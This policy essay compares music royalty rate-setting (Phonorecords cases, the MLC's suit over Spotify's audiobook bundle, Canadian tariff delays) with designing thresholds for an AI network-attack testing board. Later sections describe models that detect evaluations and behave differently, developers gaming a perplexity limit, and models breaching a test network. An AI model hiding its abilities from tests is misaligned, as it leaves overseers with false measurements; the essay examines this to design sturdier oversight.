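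The two-cent rate also acted as a ceiling. A songwriter could accept less, but no record company would agree to pay more than the law required, so inflation lowered its real value every year. Songwriters could raise it only by persuading Congress, which considered the rate as part of a general revision of copyright law that took about two decades.

### The services of July 1998

Congress made a similar mistake by tying royalty standards to a date. In 1998, when it created new licences for digital music services, some companies were already selling music channels through cable television. They had invested under the older rules, so Congress let the tribunal keep setting their royalties by the four goals described earlier. Most newer services got the market standard. According to Ruwe, a service belongs to the older class if it is audio-only, does not let listeners choose the songs, and existed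 by 31 July 1998. Satellite radio companies qualified if they held a federal broadcasting licence by then, although none had yet started broadcasting to the public.

Protecting existing investments for a few years was reasonable, but Congress set no end date. A cable service that opened in August 1998 with the same channels as an older one would have faced the market standard for the next twenty years. Tribunals that used the four goals tended to choose lower rates, so the older services had a financial advantage. The Music Modernization Act put everyone on the market standard in 2018 but kept the older services' existing rates until the end of 2027. The Copyright Royalty Board has begun a case on the rates after that, and it still treats the "preexisting" services as a separate class.

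### Adjusting without a new case

The simplest way to keep a rate up to date is to tie it to an index. The judges now do this for discs and downloads, after the long freeze at 9.1 cents. According to index figures in Newsroom America, consumer prices have risen by 13.3 per cent since November 2022, from 298.012 to 337.511, which takes the starting rate of 12 cents to 13.6 cents for 2027. The fee that college radio stations pay for songs from SESAC and Global Music Rights goes up by inflation or by 1.5 per cent, whichever is more, and will rise from $205 to $213 a station.

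Adjusting a rate by a price index depends on someone collecting the price data. A lapse in government funding prevented the October 2025 price survey, so the judges measured the college fee from September 2025 instead. The disc rate was less vulnerable to the gap because every year's calculation starts from the same 2022 figure, so an error in one year does not carry forward.

An index also corrects only for what it measures. The 13.6-cent rate keeps up with consumer prices, but that does not help a songwriter whose listeners have stopped buying discs. The rate reviews held every five years are supposed to deal with that kind of change.

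The reviews did not prevent the trouble over bundles. In 2009 the judges created a separate class for music sold with other products, and they kept it in 2013 and 2019. The 2019 rules gave the example of a customer who buys a portable device and a year of streaming for a single price, where a company adds music to something else it sells. The wording was broad enough to include a music service that added something else to its own subscription, but nothing in the example suggested that anyone expected this.

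### The streaming formula

The current rules for on-demand streaming come from a 2022 settlement and last until the end of 2027. They use several calculations at once, so that if one produces a low figure another takes over. Mechanical Licensing Collective's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the revised version of its lawsuit against Spotify, sets out the steps:

1. Take a percentage of the service's revenue and a percentage of what it pays record labels. The larger amount is the total owed for musical works.
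2. Subtract what the service pays for the performance right, for example to ASCAP and BMI.
3. Compare the remainder with a minimum for each subscriber, and take the larger amount. This is the mechanical royalty.
4. Divide that sum by the number of plays, and pay each song for its share. Songs longer than five minutes count for more.

The percentages and minimums depend on the type of service. The revenue figure is the one Music Business Worldwide gives for 2026.

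| | Standalone subscription | Bundle | Free service with advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 15.3% | 15.3% of the part counted as music | 15.3% |
| Share of payments to labels | 26.2%, but no more than $1.10 per subscriber | 24.5%, with no cap | 26.2% |
| Minimum mechanical royalty per subscriber | 60 cents | 33 cents | None |

A hypothetical standalone service charges $10 a month, pays labels $5 and pays 60 cents for performances. The revenue share of $1.53 is higher than the label share, which is capped at $1.10, so the total is $1.53 and the mechanical royalty is 93 cents. If the service cuts its price to $6 to attract customers and still pays labels $5, the revenue share falls to 92 cents and the label share of $1.10 sets the total. That leaves 50 cents after performance royalties, so the 60-cent minimum for the mechanical royalty applies and the total becomes $1.20.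 The price has fallen by 40 per cent, but the total for songwriters and publishers has fallen by only about a fifth.

The formula therefore handles a price cut quite well. It handles a change of class much less well, because a service that moves from standalone to bundle gets a smaller revenue base, a lower percentage of label payments and a lower minimum at once.

### Spotify's audiobooks

In November 2023 Spotify began giving its Premium subscribers in the United States 15 hours of audiobooks a month at no extra charge. It kept paying royalties on Premium as a standalone music service. In March 2024 it launched the Audiobooks Access plan, which offered the same 15 hours of books and some access to music for $9.99 a month. It reported Premium as a bundle from that month.

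When a customer pays one price for several things, the rules divide the money according to what each would cost on its own:

music revenue = bundle price × music price ÷ (music price + price of everything else)

In June 2024 Spotify raised its Premium prices and offered existing subscribers a Basic plan, Premium without the audiobooks, at the old prices. It valued the music in Premium at the Basic prices and the audiobooks at $9.99. The Mechanical Licensing Collective calculated the results for each plan at October 2025 prices.

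| Plan | Monthly price | Music valued at | Audiobooks valued at | Counted as music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $11.99 | $10.99 | $9.99 | $6.28 (52%) |
| Duo (two people) | $16.99 | $14.99 | $9.99 | $10.20 (60%) |
| Family (up to six) | $19.99 | $16.99 | $9.99 | $12.59 (63%) |

The revenue share in 2025 was 15.25 per cent, which gives $1.83 on the full $11.99 and 96 cents on $6.28 before the label share and the minimums are applied. Spotify valued the audiobooks it had added at $9.99, but Premium cost only a dollar more than it had without them.

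#### Two readings of "standalone"

The MLC first argued that Premium was not a bundle. The rules require the added product to have "more than token value", and Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026) reports that Judge Analisa Torres found that 15 hours of audiobooks met that test. This seems a fair reading, since many people would pay something for 15 hours of books each month. Complete Music Update's *Judge throws out MLC’s audiobooks bundle lawsuit* noted that Torres dismissed the case "with prejudice", which stops a plaintiff from filing the same claim again.

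The MLC's second argument is that the $9.99 is wrong even if Premium is a bundle. The rules require a service to value a component at its standalone price if it has one. If it has none, the service uses the average price of the closest comparable products. If nothing is comparable, it may use another reasonable measure in good faith.

The MLC argues that Audiobooks Access doesn't provide a standalone price for books because it also includes music. It also argues that no product on the market is comparable, since rivals offer either unlimited listening or a credit for a book that the customer keeps, while many popular audiobooks run longer than the 15-hour limit. That leaves the good-faith measure, for which the MLC points to the price difference between Premium and Basic, one to three dollars a month.

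Spotify replies that $9.99 is in line with the market, citing prices of $14.95 for Audible Premium Plus, $14.99 for Barnes & Noble and $9.99 for Kobo Plus (Boles, 2026, *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*). The MLC cites Audible Plus at $7.95 and a listening-only Kobo plan at $7.99. Spotify also treats the music in Audiobooks Access as part of its free, ad-funded service, so by its account the $9.99 buys only books.

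The choice of comparison makes a great difference to the Individual plan.

| Basis for valuing the audiobooks | Value | Counted as music, out of $11.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three rivals Spotify cited | $13.31 | $5.42 |
| Audiobooks Access | $9.99 | $6.28 |
| Audible Plus | $7.95 | $6.96 |
| Gap between Premium and Basic | $1.00 | $10.99 |

The MLC has the stronger argument about the word "standalone", because the price of a plan that includes music is not a price for audiobooks alone. Spotify's answer works only if the music adds nothing to what customers will pay. Spotify has acknowledged that new Audiobooks Access subscribers get ad-free on-demand music for at least some time.

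But the MLC's one-dollar figure has the same flaw as iHeart's five cents in Web IV. It is the price of adding audiobooks to a music subscription, just as iHeart's figure was only the price of extra plays. The rules require the price of each part sold separately, and few people would expect to buy 15 hours of audiobooks for a dollar.

The MLC also alleges that a principal purpose of Audiobooks Access was to create the $9.99 price. It points out that Spotify launched the plan with a 150-word press release and sells it only in the United States, though Premium subscribers in nine other countries also get audiobooks. These facts are consistent with the allegation but do not prove it, and the definition of a bundle contains no test of motive.

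#### Does the audiobook price change the bill?

Spotify has argued that a lower audiobook value would make no difference, because the label share or the minimum would then set the royalty. The MLC replies that cutting the value by even one dollar would raise royalties significantly.

At $6.28 of music revenue, the revenue share is 96 cents. The label share is larger if Spotify pays labels more than about $3.91 for each Individual subscriber. If it pays them $6, the label share is $1.47, and using the Audible Plus price would not change the royalty. Using the one-dollar value would raise it to $1.68. For the MLC's claim about a single dollar to hold on this plan, labels would have to receive less than about $4.10, roughly a third of the subscription price. They might receive that little if their own contracts also set aside part of the price for books, but those contracts are secret, so outsiders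 cannot settle the question.

Boles reports that Spotify told regulators it would owe about $290 million more for March 2024 to June 2025 if the MLC won in full, before penalties and interest. The NMPA put the loss to songwriters and publishers at about $480 million by June 2026. Spotify has not accepted the NMPA's number, but both figures work out to about $18 million a month.

#### The case up to September 2026

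In March 2025, Torres refused to reconsider her ruling on bundles but withdrew the final judgment so that the MLC could ask to amend its complaint (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). She allowed the amendment in September, and the MLC filed its new complaint on 1 October. Spotify asked her to dismiss that complaint too.

The MLC also wanted an appeals court to review the bundle ruling immediately, saying it raised a "novel question of regulatory interpretation", as Bloomberg Law's *Royalty Collective to Seek Early Appeal in Spotify Bundling Suit* (2025) reported. Spotify answered that the rules were unambiguous and that an immediate appeal would force the parties to fight in two courts at once. It added that the MLC had waited ten months to ask, according to Music Business Worldwide's *MLC vs. Spotify bundle battle intensifies as streamer opposes immediate appeal*.

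On 1 September 2026 Torres refused the early appeal because the MLC had not shown enough disagreement about the law. She also struck out Spotify's defence of "unclean hands", which can deny relief to a plaintiff who has behaved improperly in the same matter. Spotify had complained that the MLC ignored similar reporting by other services, but Torres held that the MLC need not enforce the licence against every service at the same time.

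So Premium remains a bundle for now, and the court has not decided what the audiobooks are worth. Songwriters have been paid at the lower rate since March 2024, under rules that run until the end of 2027. The three largest publishers now depend less on the outcome, because each signed a direct licence with Spotify in 2025.

### What each side wants from 2028

The next five-year case, Phonorecords V, is the judges' first chance to change the bundle rules. The services and publishers filed proposals on 5 October 2026, and Music Business Worldwide reported the main figures.

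| Proposer | Proposed rate for 2028 to 2032 |
|---|---|
| Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora | Keep the 2027 rates, including 15.35% of revenue |
| Amazon | Cut the revenue share to 13.4% |
| NMPA and the Nashville songwriters' association | The greatest of 20% of revenue, 40% of payments to labels, $2.40 per subscriber a month, or 0.4 cents per play |

Bundles are the biggest source of conflict in the case. The publishers want to change the rules on them, while four services want to keep the current deal largely in place, which would presumably preserve a lower rate for bundles.

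For an ordinary subscriber, the publishers' four calculations would give nearly the same answer. Twenty per cent of an $11.99 subscription is $2.40, which matches the publishers' charge per subscriber. If labels receive half of the subscription price, 40 per cent of their money is also $2.40. At 0.4 cents a play, 600 plays, or about 20 a day, come to $2.40 as well. The results would differ only if a service changed something. If Spotify counted just $6.28 of an $11.99 subscription as music, the revenue share would fall to $1.26, but the $2.40 charge would still apply, provided the judges extended it to bundles.

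This protects songwriters from accounting choices but raises the price sharply. The services would have to absorb the increase or pass it on, and under a per-play charge their heaviest listeners would cost them the most. The opening figures are also bargaining positions. In the previous case, Spotify and Pandora opened at 10.5 per cent and the publishers at 20 per cent, and the settlement rate started at 15.1 per cent, close to the midpoint.

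The Trichordist prefers a penny rate for every use, indexed to inflation, because it depends on a count of songs rather than a platform's accounts. A flat rate for each stream would have made the audiobook price irrelevant to the royalty. The danger of charging by the play is that royalties can exceed a station's entire revenue, as they did for some small webcasters in 2002.

Wholly AI-generated tracks may be the next problem for the formula. The Trichordist's *Phonorecords V and the "39 Steps" Problem* points out that the U.S. Copyright Office does not consider them copyrightable, and that the formula has no step for removing them. If they made up five per cent of a service's plays and drew on the royalty pool, every human songwriter would receive five per cent less for each play. A service might also try to subtract payments for AI music at the second step, as though they were performance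 royalties. The site asks the judges to limit the formula to payments for real rights in musical works. Tracks made partly by a person would still be hard to classify.

### Keeping the network-attack threshold up to date

Within a year or two, the network-attack board could face both of the problems that arose in music. Its threshold of two successes in ten attempts might stay the same while the models and networks changed, and developers would have reasons to arrange their products so that the threshold did not apply.

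The board could index its test by surveying real networks every six months and updating its mock network to match. Otherwise, a mock network built in 2027 will eventually be easier to attack than a real one, because hospitals and banks will go on improving their defences. Models are improving quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on its hardest test network describes two models that broke into it in every completed run. The board should also keep the original mock network and run new models on both versions, so that officials can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

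An exemption for old models should expire, and should cover only models that have not changed. If the board exempted every model released before 2027, a developer could keep adding abilities to an exempt model under its old name.

#### Compute cut-offs

Some AI laws set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure before training, and an auditor can check it against records of chip and electricity use.

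Compute describes how a developer made a model, much as the Supreme Court's 1908 test depended on how the medium held the music. The compute needed for the same skill can fall over time. If it halved every year, developers could use a quarter of the compute in 2027 to match a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025. The new model would fall below California's threshold but be just as good at breaking into networks. A developer could also keep training compute below the threshold and let the model spend much longer on each attack.

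Both laws allow for some correction. The European Commission can change the figure, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California counts the compute a developer uses for later training, and a state agency must recommend updates each year. An automatic index would be harder to set up, because no public agency measures training efficiency as the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures prices, and developers hold most of the data.

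The network-attack board would do best to use compute to decide which models to test first. It could test every model above the compute line and a random sample of those below it. If a smaller model in the sample succeeded three times, the board would know that the line was too high.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Such a model might succeed in one of ten attempts on the board's mock network and four of ten against a real hospital.

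This is worse than the audiobook problem in one respect. Spotify's managers chose how to report Premium, and a court can question them about that choice, but a model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer could then certify the model's score honestly and still be wrong.

The board could run the test in two versions. One would look artificial, with invented company names and no other traffic. The other would copy a working hospital network, with staff logging in and sending email. If a model scored one on the artificial version and four on the realistic one, the board would use the four. It would have to keep the realistic version secret and rebuild it often, which would cost more than a standard test. Matching scores would be only modest reassurance, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

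#### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

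Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave one word a probability of a half and the next an eighth, the geometric mean is a quarter and the perplexity is four. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that a developer could not go below without safeguards.

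This has advantages over the network-attack test. Its score is continuous, so models don't reach full marks, after which further improvement can't be measured. It also takes little compute and applies to any model that predicts text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Anthropic has an interest in the choice of measure because any such limit would apply to it, but his objection does not depend on that interest.

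Here a developer would gain by making its model look worse at predicting text, whereas most people who game a test try to raise the score, which takes some skill. The developer could stop the first stage of training early, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to find and exploit weaknesses in networks. The model's perplexity might barely change while its attacks went from succeeding one time in ten to five times in ten. Like Spotify, the developer would have moved the valuable part of its product into something the formula did not measure.

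#### Several triggers, and who chooses the class

The streaming formula suggests that the board should combine its measures. A developer would have to add safeguards if its model succeeded more than twice on either version of the network test, or if the model's perplexity fell below a set limit. A developer that relied on reinforcement learning might avoid the perplexity limit but still have to add safeguards because of the network test, while a model that recognised both versions of the network might still cross the perplexity limit. Combining the measures would cause more false alarms. A model built only for translation might predict text extremely well and be useless for attacks, so its developer should be able to seek an exemption by giving the board's testers full access to the model.

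Several triggers would not be enough if a developer could choose a more lenient set. The bundle class weakened every part of the streaming formula at once. The board might create a similar class for "defensive security tools", with a threshold of five successes, because hospitals need such tools to find their own weaknesses. Developers could then add a vulnerability scanner to a general-purpose model and call the package a security tool. The board should test the most capable version that a customer can reach, including the model without the scanner.

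The board should also decide which class applies before the developer benefits from the classification. Spotify reclassified Premium on its own, and the MLC had to sue to challenge the change. More than two years later, Spotify is still making the lower payments. A developer that wanted the threshold of five would have to apply to the board, and its model would be subject to the threshold of two until the board decided.

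## Why were decisions so slow, and what shortened them?

The dispute over Spotify's audiobooks has lasted more than two years, but royalty tribunals have kept songwriters waiting longer. In Phonorecords III, the US royalty judges set streaming rates for 2018 to 2022 and published the final version in August 2023, seven months after that period ended. In Canada, music users often learned the official price of a song two years or more after they had played it.

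### Phonorecords III

The Copyright Royalty Board opened the case two years before the new rates were due to start.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | The judges open the case |
| March 2017 | They adopt a settlement on discs and downloads |
| 1 January 2018 | The rate period begins |
| 27 January 2018 | The judges issue a first decision on streaming, by two votes to one |
| November 2018 | They issue the final decision, with a new rule on bundles |
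| February 2019 | The decision appears in the government's official journal |
| August 2020 | The D.C. Circuit throws out part of it |
| October 2020 | The case formally returns to the judges |
| July 2022 | The judges rule again |
| 31 December 2022 | The rate period ends |
| August 2023 | The final rates appear |
| February 2024 | Services must report what they still owe |

The first decision came only 26 days into the rate period, after about 25 months of work. Motions, revisions and the Register's legal review took another 12 months, the appeal took 21, and the judges' second attempt took 33, longer than their first.

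#### What went wrong in 2018

In *George Johnson v. CRB* (2020), the D.C. Circuit found three faults in the Copyright Royalty Board's decision. The most serious was that the Board had removed every cap on the label share without warning. The streaming formula had capped that share in eight of ten types of service. The Board also raised the revenue share from 10.5 to 15.1 per cent, and the label share from between 17 and 22 per cent to 26.2 per cent. Without a cap, a service owes more for songs whenever the labels raise their prices, which no tribunal controls. If the labels' charge rose from $5 to $7 a subscriber, the label share would rise from $1.31 to $1.83. The cap in today's rules would hold it at $1.10.

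Nobody had proposed this combination before or during the five-week hearing. Google suggested removing the caps only after the evidence had closed, and with much lower percentages. The services therefore had no chance to bring evidence against the new structure. Judge Strickler objected to this in his dissent from the first decision. The other two judges could have reopened the evidence in the nine months before the final decision, but did not.

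The judges had also refused to use the previous settlement as a comparison deal because the services could not show why the parties had agreed to it, but they never explained why that mattered. On appeal, the government's lawyers said the old rates were too low and out of date. That may have been right, but a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so one more paragraph of explanation in the 2018 decision might have been enough to satisfy the court.

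The last fault concerned the rule for bundles, which the judges rewrote after the first decision. The first version valued the music at the price of the bundle minus the separate price of everything else in it. The second valued the music at its own separate price. At Spotify's later prices, an $11.99 plan with $9.99 of audiobooks would count as $2.00 of music under the first version and $10.99 under the second, although Spotify's bundle came under different rules. The publishers had asked for a change in a motion for "clarification". The judges found that the motion did not meet the strict test for a rehearing, then adopted a rule close to the one the publishers wanted. The court sent the rule back because the judges had not identified any law that let them make the change.

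#### The second attempt

The Copyright Royalty Board took twenty months to rule again. It collected new arguments and evidence. Before deciding, it asked the parties in December 2021 to comment on an alternative structure, which it had failed to do the first time. It heard no live witnesses, at the parties' request.

The July 2022 ruling kept the revenue share of 15.1 per cent, phased in from 11.4 per cent in 2018. It restored the old caps, the old label percentages and the first version of the bundle rule. The judges and the parties then took another thirteen months to turn the ruling into regulations, although by November 2022 the parties disagreed only about the label percentages for nine kinds of service. At the end, the judges were still applying the four goals Congress had repealed in October 2018, because the repeal did not cover cases already under way.

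#### Paying the difference

Amazon, Google and Pandora argued on appeal that the judges could not apply rates published in 2019 to songs streamed in 2018. When old rates have no end date, new ones normally start about two months after publication, which would have meant April 2019. But the Copyright Act lets the parties agree on a different date. The judges had announced the rate period in 2016 and the services had repeated it in their own filings, so the court treated this as agreement and upheld the January 2018 start. Otherwise, the services could have paid the old rates for another fifteen months.

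The services paid interim rates while the case continued, and had six months after August 2023 to report the difference. They had underpaid by $419.2 million for 2021 and 2022, according to Billboard's *Songwriters & Publishers Due Nearly $400M After Final Streaming Royalty Rate Determination* (2024). However, in 2021 most services had calculated their unmatched royalties for 2018 to 2020 at the original rates, which the court had already thrown out. The final rates reduced that total by about $28.8 million, according to The MLC's *Adjustments to Phonorecords III Royalties*.

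That left about $390 million. But Billboard's *Publishers and songwriters are due hundreds of millions in additional royalties* (2024) reported that $137.8 million of it was performance royalties, most of which the services had already paid, so the new money came to about $252 million.

The MLC could not pay out the older royalties it had matched until the rates were final. It planned to start paying in spring 2024 and expected to continue into 2025, according to The MLC's *Phono 3 royalties update* (2024). Some songwriters therefore waited more than six years for money from songs streamed in January 2018.

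The services could use the underpaid money in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, holding $250 million for two years is worth about $25 million. A company loses little by appealing when the interim rate is lower than the rate it expects to owe. This does not show that any service prolonged the case on purpose, and the publishers appealed too.

### Canada's retroactive tariffs

In Canada, a collecting society proposes a tariff, users may object, and the Copyright Board approves the tariff with any changes it thinks necessary. Under the old law, a society filed by 31 March for a tariff that would start the following January. That gave the Board nine months, and it almost never finished in time.

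In a 2015 study for the government, the law professor Jeremy de Beer measured the delays. *Best practices in administrative decision-making* (Daly, 2016), also commissioned by the government, includes his figures.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From filing to approval | 3.5 years |
| From the tariff's start date to approval | 2.2 years |
| Wait so far for tariffs still pending in March 2015 | 5.3 years |
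| From filing to a hearing, where the Board held one | Just over 3 years |
| From the hearing to approval | Almost 1.3 years |

A Senate committee reported in 2016 that approving a tariff was taking between 3.5 and 7 years. The Supreme Court of Canada also remarked on how retroactive some tariffs had become.

Slow decisions hurt both music users and rights owners. Canada Gazette's *Time Limits in Respect of Matters Before the Copyright Board Regulations* (2020) explains that a company planning a streaming service could not know what it would owe, so it might delay the launch or give up. Some users kept money in reserve in case the rate rose. Owners had trouble collecting years later, and a bar that had since closed was unlikely to pay. According to openparliament.ca, an official told Parliament that the copyright community broadly agreed that retroactive tariffs were bad for both sides.

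### Where the time went

The government identified the Board's deliberation after hearings, which took a median of 1.44 years and up to three, as a significant cause of delay. De Beer's averages suggest that deliberation accounted for the smaller part of the delay. On average, a contested tariff waited three years for its hearing, more than twice as long as it then waited for a decision. The Board held hearings in only 28 per cent of cases, and the averages imply that tariffs without one still took about three years.

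#### Questions before evidence, or evidence before questions

Some of that time went on written questions, which the parties sent each other before filing their main evidence. The Board stepped in only when they could not agree about what to answer. Trade associations then had to persuade their members to supply the information. In one radio case, the Board complained of "systematic obstruction" by many stations. It had a court's powers to compel answers but chose not to use them, though it warned that it might be less patient in future.

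American cases run in the opposite order, with parties filing written evidence before they can demand documents from each other. This discourages speculative requests, but experts must build their models before seeing the other side's licences. A party can also change its position after the evidence closes, as Google did in Phonorecords III. Neither order has produced quick decisions, so it probably matters more whether someone with authority limits the questions at the start.

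#### Staff and money

Liberal MP Stéphane Dion, speaking in Parliament, blamed an apparent lack of resources for much of the Canadian delay. The legal blog Excess Copyright (2019) disagreed, pointing out that a single Federal Court judge with one clerk decides drug patent cases more complicated than anything before the Board, which had a growing staff of lawyers and economists.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a patent judge decides a dispute between a few companies, while a tariff can bind a whole industry. But it shows that extra staff will not help much if the parties control the timetable.

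#### Appeals and the value of waiting

Daly considered whether Parliament could shorten cases by restricting appeals. He concluded that the Canadian constitution guarantees some review by the courts, and that telling judges to defer to the Board would mostly change what the parties argued about. Phonorecords III suggests that restricting appeals would also have a drawback. The appeal took 21 months, but without it the services would have been bound by a structure they had no chance to contest.

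Delay can also suit one of the parties. The Canada Gazette lists repeated procedural motions and requests to postpone cases among the causes. Most copyright tribunals in the Commonwealth can order a party to pay the other side's costs, which makes such tactics more expensive, but the Canadian Board could not. Daly's first recommendation was to give it that power.

### What Canada changed

The government raised the Board's budget by more than 30 per cent in 2018 and appointed new members. Amendments that took effect in April 2019 required the Board to work as quickly as fairness allows, let case managers control the timetable, and made societies file earlier and for longer periods. The amendments appear not to have adopted Daly's recommendation on costs, judging by the Gazette's account of the main changes.

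Deadlines followed in December 2020:

- If the Board holds a hearing, it must decide within 12 months of the last day for submissions.
- If it holds no hearing, it must decide before the tariff takes effect.
- It can extend either limit only in exceptional circumstances, and must publish its reasons.
- It cannot restart the 12 months by asking the parties another question.

According to the Copyright Board of Canada's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025), every tariff decision in the three years to March 2025 met the legal requirements, and the courts overturned none for unfair procedure. In the last of those years, the Board, with a staff of 26, resolved 43 proposed tariffs and received 34. However, it could not collect enough answers to report whether the parties found the process efficient.

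However, the same report says the Board still has an "inventory of retroactive cases", and one later decision shows how both statements can be true. In October 2020, SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters and publishers, filed a tariff for non-commercial radio for 2022 to 2024, more than fourteen months before it was due to start. Nobody objected to it. According to the Copyright Board of Canada (2025), the case opened in June 2025, and the Board issued its decision two months later. By then the tariff period had been over for almost eight months, but the legal deadline was still more than ten months away.

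The Board had chosen a written hearing, so the 12 months ran from the last day for submissions, in July 2025. The time limits did not require it to open the case sooner, and once it did, it needed only 60 days. Before that, the case had waited in a queue for four years and eight months, which a deadline for the decision could not shorten.

Excess Copyright (2021) had argued that the new rules let the Board keep cases open for too long after a hearing. The radio case showed that the rules left a bigger gap before the hearing. American time limits also cover only part of the process. The Copyright Royalty Board's eleven-month limit runs from the last settlement talks to the first decision, and excludes motions, appeals and any second attempt. The old arbitration panels had a limit of 180 days, yet internet radio stations waited nearly four years for their first rate.

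Newer Canadian cases may be doing better. The Board decided the levy on blank recording media for 2025 to 2027 in November 2025, ten months into the period, which is still late but less than half the old average. Money, new members, case managers and deadlines all arrived within about two and a half years, so no one can tell from the figures which helped most. The Board plans to consult on changes to its regulations (2026), and in November 2025 it signed an agreement with the World Intellectual Property Organization to promote mediation and similar ways of settling disputes.

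### Settling in ten months

Phonorecords IV, which set the American rates for 2023 to 2027, went much faster. The parties filed their opening streaming proposals in 2021 and settled about ten months later, in August 2022, according to Music Business Worldwide. The Copyright Royalty Board (2022) published the rates on 30 December, two days before they took effect.

The compulsory negotiation period at the start of a case did little to speed up the settlement, since it had produced no streaming deal in either case. The parties settled once they had a better idea of what a trial would produce. Google and Apple had tied their opening proposals to the result of Phonorecords III, which was still unresolved. On 1 July 2022 the judges in that case set the 2022 revenue share at 15.1 per cent. The parties settled the next month, at a rate that started at 15.1 per cent for 2023. The timing does not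 prove that the ruling caused the settlement, but the quick settlement probably depended on the outcome of the slower case.

If Phonorecords V takes as long, the parties will settle in August 2027, with four months to spare. A settlement may be harder to reach this time because the parties have no recent ruling to guide them and the judges must now apply the market standard to mechanical royalties.

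#### What speed cost

The quickest part of Phonorecords III was the settlement on discs and downloads. The judges adopted it in March 2017, nine months before it took effect. It kept the royalty at 9.1 cents a song, and George Johnson was the only participant who objected. He wanted the original 1909 rate of two cents adjusted for inflation, which would have come to about 50 cents, though he told the appeal court he would welcome any increase.

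The D.C. Circuit (2020) replied that an inflation adjustment might well have been reasonable, but the law did not require one. It accepted the judges' view that the publishers' and songwriters' associations could be expected to protect their members' interests. So the rate stayed at 9.1 cents until the end of 2022. The part of Phonorecords III that finished on time left songwriters with a rate that had lost about a quarter of its 2006 value by the end of 2020.

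The fast streaming settlement had a drawback too, because it included the bundle rules that the MLC and Spotify have been fighting over since 2024. A hearing might have shown that the parties understood "standalone" differently, or both sides might have missed the problem there too. A tribunal can save time by accepting whatever the largest parties agree on, but some of the arguments it avoids will end up in court later.

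Interim rates can prolong a dispute because they make waiting easier. In Phonorecords III, services could keep streaming and songwriters kept receiving some money during the wait. Adding interest to any later correction would remove most of the gain from delay, whichever side the interim rate favoured.

### A threshold that cannot wait

AI capabilities can change much faster than music prices. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the Institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed.

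Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favored the models, which ran without safeguards, faced no active defenders, and had extra access at the start because of a setup error. The result does not show that either model could break into a well-guarded hospital, but it does show that success rates can go from zero to 100% within a few model releases.

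Suppose hospitals had asked the network-attack board in April 2026 to lower its threshold from two successes to one. The table shows when they would have had an answer if the board had taken as long as the royalty tribunals did.

| Pace | Answer |
|---|---|
| Phonorecords IV, from opening proposals to settlement | February 2027 |
| Canada's 12-month limit, if submissions closed at once | April 2027 |
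| Phonorecords III, first decision | May 2028 |
| The average Canadian tariff before the reforms | October 2029 |
| Phonorecords III, final rates | November 2033 |

Even the fastest of these would have come after the Institute's hardest network was compromised. The European bodies that write standards for the AI Act have also missed their deadlines.

When a royalty rate was set late, the services could still work out what they owed for 2021 and pay it in 2024. A late threshold can't be made up for in this way. If criminals use an unprotected model to copy a hospital's patient records, the developer can pay compensation, but nobody can make the records private again. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can at least add identity checks afterwards, but it can't add them to copies the public has already downloaded.

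#### An interim threshold

The board therefore needs an interim rule that errs towards safety. In music, the old rate normally continues until the new one starts. If the board copied this, the old threshold, which requires safeguards only when a model succeeds more than twice, would apply until the case ended. A developer whose model succeeded exactly twice would gain from every month of delay, because it could release the model without the safeguards that the proposed threshold of one would require. The board's staff could instead apply the threshold of one within thirty days, based on their own tests, while the board held a full hearing over the next six months. This would give the developer a reason to want a quick decision.

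The drawbacks are that some security professionals would lose access to a useful model while they waited, even though the final decision might be that two was right all along, and that hospitals would have less reason to hurry. The interim threshold should continue if the board misses its six-month limit, because an automatic expiry would reward a developer for stalling. But the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

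The staff would make the first decision quickly, but it would not be final. The hearing would protect the people that a fast decision leaves out. A rural clinic could not answer a technical proposal in thirty days, but it could in six months, particularly if the levy on developers paid for a tester.

#### Starting the clock and surviving an appeal

The time limit should run from the day somebody files a request, so that the board cannot meet its target by leaving cases unopened, as the Canadian Board could with the radio tariff. The board also needs testers on the payroll before the request arrives. Running the model should not slow the board down. The Institute put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, so ten runs would cost less than $1,700 and 200 runs about $34,000. The board could therefore afford a much larger sample than ten. Staff time and building the networks would cost more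 than the runs.

Before adopting a rule that nobody had proposed, such as a threshold of one on a network with defenders, the board should publish a draft and take evidence on it for two or three weeks. The royalty judges skipped that step in 2018 and then spent 33 months on their second attempt.

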